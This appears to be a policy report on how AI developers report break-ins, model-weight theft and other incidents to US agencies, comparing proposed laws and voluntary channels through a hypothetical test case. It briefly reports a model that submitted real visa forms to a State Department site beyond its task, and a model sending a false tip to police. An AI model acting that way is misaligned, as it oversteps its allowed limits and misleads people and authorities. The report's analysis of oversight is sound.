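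Security clearances solve only part of this problem. An agency can show classified information to a cleared employee, but that person may not be allowed to share it with the engineer who has to fix the weakness. Anthropic's request for faster clearances suggests that too few people in the industry had them in 2025. A developer may also need a secure room and approved equipment to receive some information.

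In testimony published by the Hudson Institute, a think tank, David Feith argued that the United States needs a new "counterintelligence map". During the Cold War, government laboratories, military sites and a fairly small group of defence contractors held much of the country's most sensitive technology. Private AI developers, chip factories and data centres now hold a large share of it, and Feith wants the security agencies to follow it there. Procedures designed for a defence contractor may fit badly at a company that sells chatbots to the public and has few employees with security clearances.

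FBI agents building a criminal case may also be reluctant to tell the company what they have found, because its employees could become witnesses or even suspects. In the recorder case, OpenAI may have to wait until the trial to learn some of the evidence about its former engineer.

An agency that would rather keep watching a hacking group may also choose not to help a developer shut the group out. The developer would think the agency had failed to help, even if the agency was making good use of the developer's report.

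Staffing is another concern, and the House Intelligence Committee held two hearings on related problems in July 2026. When it announced one of them, the committee cited "significant gaps in the federal counterintelligence posture", which had led state governments to do more themselves (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). At the other, former officials warned that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to DiMolfetta's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Former officials often think their old agencies need more support, but the committee's Republican majority had less reason to criticise a Republican administration.

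CISA also has new responsibilities under the June executive order's framework for early access to advanced models, and a subcommittee chair promised to watch closely how it carried them out, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. It still has to finish its overdue rule on incident reporting, which will bring in many more reports. As the Frontier Model Forum warned in May, a mechanism for receiving reports does not give an agency the capacity to act on them.

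Older sharing programmes have struggled too. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of threat indicators shared through CISA's automated system had fallen by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022.

### Is reciprocity failing, or is it out of sight?

Much of the evidence fits both explanations. The public would see broad statements about collaboration and no details if agencies were regularly warning developers in secret, or if they had little to offer and wanted to hide that. The NSA's December statement therefore does little to show which explanation is right.

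Some evidence suggests that the government is helping developers privately. The September advisory contained details that probably came from more than the developers' own reports, so agencies were collecting relevant intelligence and were willing to release some of it. The government also keeps other dealings with developers secret. The White House finalised its voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August but had not published it by the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The NSA has a key role in that testing, and its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). An agency that does not name the companies in voluntary tests is unlikely to publicise a warning to a company about a spy.

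The argument that the government is failing developers rests on a longer pattern. Developers asked for better intelligence in 2025 and again in 2026, former officials told Congress that the agencies were falling behind, and the first detailed warning about distillation came nearly two years after the campaigns began. Developers are also hiring their own intelligence veterans. Constantin quotes the head of Strider, a security company, as saying that big technology companies are targeted "in the same way" as countries. Companies might hire these veterans because the government's help is inadequate, but also because they need staff who can receive and understand classified warnings.

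What the government gives back probably varies by company and by type of threat. The FBI clearly helps when there is a suspect to arrest. The government has also helped developers against distillation, but that help has been general and late. A few large developers with security clearances and former officials on staff may receive useful warnings about foreign hackers and spies while smaller ones receive almost nothing. The NSA's phrase "select AI firms" is consistent with that.

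Each year the FBI, NSA and CISA could publish how many reports they received from AI developers, how long they typically took to give a useful reply, and how many warnings they sent to individual companies. These figures would answer much of the question without exposing a source. The most informative figure would be how many of the warnings told a company about something it had not already noticed.

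Suppose developers made 60 reports in a year. If the agencies had sent them 40 specific warnings, including 15 about threats the companies had missed, the help would be real but hidden. If the agencies had sent only two, both about attacks the companies had already stopped, they would be giving back too little. Agencies could inflate the total by counting every bulletin they forwarded, so developers would also have to report, anonymously if necessary, how often a warning had led them to change something.

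The reports to Congress under the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would provide some of this information about distillation, because they would have to assess the government's assistance to model owners. But officials would be assessing their own work, and the assessment would not cover break-ins or spies on a developer's staff.

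## What would make developers report more, and sooner?

Developers would probably report more break-ins if the law asked for a short first notice based on suspicion, kept it confidential and limited its use against the company. One bill in Congress comes close to this. It would cover break-ins that reach model weights, as well as dangerous capabilities and behaviour in models, but it would not clearly cover stolen research secrets like those a hacker took from OpenAI in 2023. A reporting deadline also has no effect until a company notices the intruder, so earlier reports depend partly on better detection.

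### Washington's demand for immediate reports

Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) write in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that the White House began demanding faster reports in October 2026, after Anthropic reported incidents involving government systems. In one case, Anthropic had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a visa form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real State Department website and submitted the form there. Anthropic's testing produced 20 incomplete applications this way in May and August.

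The president's Super Intelligence Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). At its first formal meeting, the force put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents. The next day the NSA, CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology published voluntary practices for incidents in which an AI agent crosses its operator's limits. They include channels for reporting near misses, events that could have become incidents but did not. The force is working to a 120-day deadline (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). If the 120 days began at that first meeting, they will end in mid-February 2027.

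Michael is an awkward choice for this job. He wrote the memo that justified the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, and in October he vowed to use export controls against developers that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. The threat may produce more reports, but it also gives developers a reason to make them less candid.

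The force has urged agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item on a software company's website. Even if the report is right, agencies could ignore the advice, and following it would not stop a state attorney general or a shareholder from suing.

### A test case

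Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027, a developer's security staff discover that someone used an engineer's stolen password to log in to a server holding the weights of a released model. The intruder's tools resemble those of a foreign intelligence service, but criminals use similar ones. Some of the logs are missing, so the staff cannot tell whether any weights left the network. A forensics firm expects to need three weeks to find out.

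If the law required a report only after a confirmed theft, the developer would not have to report until about 22 March, and would never have to if it could not reconstruct the logs. The intruder might still be inside the network in the weeks before then, when help from the FBI or NSA would be most useful.

### National security cases

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) would make developers decide in advance what counts as an incident. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose unacceptable risks to national security. The developer might argue that the model cannot help people without cybersecurity expertise find and exploit software flaws, and cite a test in which novices did no better with the model than without it.

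Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The first notice would briefly describe what led to the incident, its effects and what the developer had done about it. The agency could then coordinate an emergency response. Afterwards, it could demand documents and access to the model to find the cause, and order every relevant developer to improve its security.

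This definition covers near misses, as reporting rules do in nuclear power, aviation and biological research. In 2024, for instance, the operator of an American nuclear plant reported that a backup containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor was about to melt down.

In the test case, the deadline would depend on what the developer had written. If it had claimed that its security would keep the weights out of foreign hands, the intrusion would weaken that claim, and the first notice would be due by Tuesday 2 March. If it had written only about what customers could do with the model, it could argue that a stolen password did not weaken its claims. Ortega admits that developers would have an incentive to make as few claims as possible, and suggests that the agency review each case before release to ensure it includes some broad claims.

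That would help, but two other gaps matter more for break-ins. The proposal covers incidents caused by publicly released systems, so it would not cover the theft of a model still in training. It also doesn't specify how strong the evidence must be before an event "weakens" a claim. With the logs missing, the company's lawyers could take more than 24 hours to settle that question.

The proposal would do little to reduce developers' fear of reporting. It doesn't protect them from lawsuits, and one company's report could lead to mandatory changes across the industry. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the US nuclear regulator stationed at least two inspectors at every plant. Ortega cites this as a model of learning from incidents, but a developer might read it as a warning that an honest report can lead to closer oversight.

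### Reporting theft before anyone is harmed

Arnold and Llerena criticised the state AI laws for covering thefts only when someone is hurt, and want developers to report model theft and loss of control even when there is no harm. They also want reports of other events likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a security failure. Short reports take little effort, they reason, so the law can require them in many situations and save longer disclosures for serious cases.

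A company that is busy containing an incident could send a simple notice first and a fuller report later. Companies could make some reports anonymous or combine several into one. Regulators could update reporting definitions and investigate when a report left out something important. States would share what they learned with federal agencies, which have more expertise in national security.

These ideas would reduce the burden of reporting and the risk of leaks, but Arnold and Llerena do not specify how certain a company must be that a theft has happened. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Nathaniel Moran, does specify this. It would require a developer to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a reportable event had occurred. Reportable events include unauthorised access to model weights and attempted thefts that could credibly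 have succeeded. They also include attempts by a model to evade human control, capabilities that could seriously help with cyberattacks or weapons, and near misses that the developer escaped only by luck.

The bill suits the test case well. Opening the server probably counts as unauthorised access to the weights, so the developer would have to report to the Commerce Department by Monday 8 March. If the danger was continuing, the department would have to require a faster report. The developer would describe what it knew about any suspected attacker, the method of attack and the weakness that let the intruder in, and add further facts later. The state laws do not require most of this information.

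Moran's bill would also address several of the legal deterrents. Reports would be exempt from public records laws, and filing one would not waive attorney-client privilege. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the company that filed it, except to enforce the reporting law. Governments could not use the information to regulate or penalise the company. These protections would still apply if Commerce passed the report to the FBI or an intelligence agency.

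Under the bill, the maximum penalty for not reporting would be $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate offence. In the earlier illustrative example, a company with a 20 per cent chance of getting caught would report only if the fine exceeded $12.5 million. The maximum total fine would pass that amount on the seventh day after the deadline. The fines in the state laws are much less likely to change a company's decision.

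Under an important exception to the bill's protections, officials could still use a report to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk" to national security or public safety. The Commerce Department, which would receive the reports, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, and it could presumably describe a similar order as preventing a national security risk. Congress could reduce developers' fear of such an order by requiring a second agency to approve any restriction based on a company's own report.

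Reports could also still leak. Commerce would have to tell ten congressional leaders and committee chairs about each report, within 48 hours if the danger was imminent or continuing and within 30 days otherwise. This would let Congress check what the department did with the reports, but it would also spread news of unconfirmed intrusions to ten political offices.

The bill's largest gap is in reporting stolen research secrets. It would not clearly cover OpenAI's 2023 forum breach or the recorder in OpenAI's conference room, because the theft clause concerns model weights, and neither incident is known to have exposed any. The Commerce Department could add such cases by regulation if they threatened serious harm to national security.

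By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). A separate bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set uniform national standards for incident reporting to avoid a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Uniform standards would make reporting easier, but whether they led to more reports of theft would depend on how "incident" was defined.

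### Voluntary channels

A voluntary channel avoids the argument over definitions, because a company can report whatever worries it. Section 4(f) of the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the Commerce Department set one up. Owners of closed models could use it to share information "voluntarily, quickly, and confidentially" about distillation attacks and the resellers that provide fraudulent accounts.

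The bill's channel would not cover the test case, in which a thief copies a model's weights from a server, because the bill defines an attack in terms of querying a model. The bill also sets no deadline for reports and, as introduced, does not protect companies from lawsuits over what they share.

Developers also seem more willing already to report distillation than other kinds of event. OpenAI and Anthropic published their accusations against Chinese companies without any such channel. The main benefit of a channel would probably be better evidence, because a company could privately send the account records that it leaves out of a blog post. Developers have complained that antitrust risk deters them, and Just Security suggests that Congress add a safe harbour to the bill so that they could also compare such records with one another.

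The Frontier Model Forum has a voluntary channel, which its members have so far used only among themselves. The Forum argues that the channel's narrow scope keeps it useful. It also reports that the first year led to concrete security improvements at member companies, but it gives no examples.

In the test case, the developer could send the intruder's network addresses to other members on the first day. If another company found the same addresses in its logs, both would have stronger evidence of a wider operation, though the government might still receive no report.

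The Forum has some reason to warn against sharing that triggers reporting duties, since a company should not be fined for forwarding a warning. Congress could solve this by making the intrusion itself trigger the duty. The victim would then have to report the intrusion whether or not it had told the Forum, and sharing the addresses would create no further duty.

Some of the Frontier Model Forum's other advice would weaken reporting. The Forum wants definitions tied to concrete thresholds or categories of harm, and would generally keep the sharing of near misses voluntary. Precise definitions prevent a flood of useless reports, but the state laws miss most thefts because their thresholds are based on harm. A threshold based on what the intruder reached could be just as precise.

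### A recipient that cannot punish

The Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected voluntary reports from American aviation since 1975 and is well regarded. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, had the space agency NASA run it. NASA removes details that identify whoever reported, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than 2 million reports and has revealed hazards that other sources missed.

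*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting in nine industries, including aviation, nuclear power, health care and rail. Wei and Heim attribute the aviation system's success to NASA's independence, protections for people who report, and the industry's involvement in the early design.

Copying the design does not guarantee the same result. The rail regulator set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies took part. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would take part more readily, because the companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Wei and Heim also note that labour unions help run some aviation reporting programmes, but AI companies have almost no unions.

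Anonymity would be especially difficult in AI because only a few companies could have written a report about a break-in at a frontier developer, whereas thousands of pilots could have written one about a confusing runway sign. In the test case, a neutral body could quickly receive a warning about the stolen password, but it would have to give the FBI the company's name before anyone could investigate.

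A neutral recipient would therefore work better for near misses, where officials want to learn from many small failures and rarely need to act on any one of them. Such failures are common in other fields. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1 per cent caused major harm. Their comparison covers accidents and rights violations rather than spying and hacking, so it is weaker evidence about break-ins.

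### Reports by employees

An employee can report what managers decide to keep quiet. OpenAI's staff learned of the forum breach in April 2023. If one of them had called the FBI then, the bureau could have known about it about 15 months before the newspaper story. An employee may not dare to call without legal protection from dismissal and a lawful way to share confidential information.

The strictest governance model that Mitch and colleagues set out includes whistleblower reports and protections alongside inspections and compulsory incident reports. Protecting employees who speak up would make it riskier for a company to stay silent. With a $1 million fine, the company in the earlier example would report only if its chance of getting caught was at least about 87 per cent. If the fine had reached $60 million after 30 days at $2 million a day, Laube and Böhme's formula would lower that threshold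 to about 10 per cent. A few employees willing to speak could plausibly make detection that likely, even without audits.

Employee reports have limits too. In the test case, perhaps a dozen people would know about the break-in, so managers could guess who had called the FBI even if the bureau kept the name secret. Tighter security would shrink that group. An employee outside the security team might also misunderstand what happened, so an agency would have to check the report before acting on it.

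### Experience with mandates and incentives

Other industries have tried both voluntary and compulsory security rules, and their experience suggests that a voluntary system is likely to leave gaps. American electricity companies had voluntary reliability standards for years, but some did not fully follow them. Mitch and colleagues found that the industry body running the standards asked for stronger powers, and that Congress made the standards enforceable after a huge blackout in 2003.

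Compulsory rules fail too if the regulator lacks the staff to enforce them. The office that enforces American health privacy law lost 30 per cent of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had only 60, while complaints and data breaches rose sharply. A new AI reporting office could also be short of staff, especially if it had to examine every near miss.

The government could use contracts to encourage reporting without a general mandate. Under another model from Mitch and colleagues, developers would have to report incidents to keep their authorisation to sell to federal agencies. Developers could avoid the duty by giving up those customers, so the government would have to keep the rules light enough for them to accept. A similar programme for cloud services became so slow that some agencies used services it had not approved.

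Two other models rely on the industry. In one, developers would certify one another's security through a joint body, with incident reporting as a condition. In the other, they would regulate themselves and cooperate with the government on selected problems. Mitch and colleagues expect these models to burden companies least but produce weaker security. They could not determine which kind of regime works best, because few companies publish data on their security.

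The wording of a mandate also affects what companies report. Some state data breach laws exempted encrypted data, and Wei and Heim describe research showing that companies then did not report thefts in which the hacker had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1 per cent fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. AI developers could similarly exploit a rule that covered only "confirmed" theft by not investigating thoroughly enough to confirm one.

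### The designs compared

The table shows how each design would work in the test case, in which the developer discovers the intrusion on 1 March but cannot confirm the attacker or the loss until about 22 March.

| Design | First report | Recipient | Main cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| National security case (Ortega) | 2 March, if the intrusion weakens a claim | A government agency | Possible investigation and compulsory changes, with no protection from lawsuits |
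| Broader transparency law (Arnold and Llerena) | A simple notice, with no fixed deadline; unclear whether suspicion is enough | A state or federal agency | A short notice, then a confidential fuller report |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | By 8 March, or sooner if the danger continues | Commerce Department | Continuing updates; ten congressional leaders learn of it |
| Section 4(f) channel | None, because it covers only distillation and fraudulent accounts | Commerce Department | None |
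| Frontier Model Forum exchange | Whenever the company chooses | Other members | Competitors learn of a weakness |
| Neutral recipient | Whenever the company chooses | A body with no power to punish | Low, unless others can identify the company |
| Protected employee report | Whenever an employee decides to speak | A designated authority | The company loses control of the timing |

Only the national security case and Moran's bill set a firm deadline, and only the bill clearly applies when a company has a suspicion it cannot confirm. The other designs could supplement a mandate. For example, employees could expose companies that ignored it, and the Forum could warn other targets while the agencies were still reading the first notice.

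### Immunity or accountability?

A company will be more candid if nobody can use its report against it. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72 per cent of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law kept the reports out of court. But victims and regulators may need the same facts to hold a careless company responsible. Hoefer points out that a candid report may show when a company discovered a problem, what its engineers knew and which safeguards failed.

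Moran's bill protects the report but not the conduct it describes. If the developer in the test case had ignored warnings about the stolen password for months, a customer could still sue and prove this with other evidence, such as emails or witnesses. The distinction is reasonable, but it helps customers less when only the company knows about the break-in, because without the report they might never learn of it.

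The bill is too generous to companies that report late. A developer that waited six months would risk heavy fines for the delay, but its report would have the same protection in court as one filed on time. Congress could limit that protection to companies that met the deadline and told the truth, which would give managers another reason to report quickly.

The ban on using reports to regulate a company also conflicts with Ortega's plan, in which the agency learns from each incident and orders developers to improve their security. If officials learned from a report that a developer had left a serious weakness unfixed, they would need some power to require a fix. The bill's national security exception might give them that power, but it might also let them order the developer to withdraw the model. A clearer rule would let officials require developers to fix a reported weakness but forbid fines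 based on the report.

Wei and Heim found that few systems manage both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because the two aims need different rules. They suggest running a separate system for each. For AI, that could mean requiring developers to report suspected theft to an agency that can act on the reports, and letting them report near misses voluntarily to a body that cannot punish them.

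### Speed or accuracy?

A very short deadline produces more false alarms. Suppose developers find 200 suspicious intrusions a year, of which 10 are real attempts by foreign states. A 24-hour rule would produce about 200 reports. If a week of checking let developers rule out 150 of the false alarms, a seven-day rule would produce 50 reports, but the agencies would hear about the real attempts six days later.

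The shorter deadline is probably better when an intruder has reached a model's weights, because six days could be enough for a thief to finish copying them, and two hundred short notices a year seem manageable for the FBI or CISA. For lesser incidents, a week would give companies time to rule out most false alarms.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines produce unreliable reports if they require a company to give the cause and effects of an incident before it has determined them. This is a good reason to ask for less in the first notice, but not to delay it. On 2 March, the developer in the test case could say which server the intruder opened, what it did not yet know and whom to call. It could also label its suspicion about a foreign state as low confidence, making it easier to withdraw if the forensics firm concluded that the intruder was an ordinary criminal.

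Even a very short reporting deadline would have removed only part of the delay in recent cases. In the Medicare case, a 24-hour rule would have moved OpenAI's warning from 10 September to about 13 August, still 55 days after the break-in. In another case Hoefer describes, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic did not detect this until late September and told the police in early October.

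To shorten the rest of the delay, developers would have to search their records more often and keep better ones. The voluntary practices of October 2026 include keeping tamper-resistant logs of what AI agents do. Similar logs for the servers that hold model weights would help developers investigate intrusions by people. With them, the developer in the test case could have checked on the first day whether any weights had left the network, instead of waiting three weeks for a forensics firm to find out.
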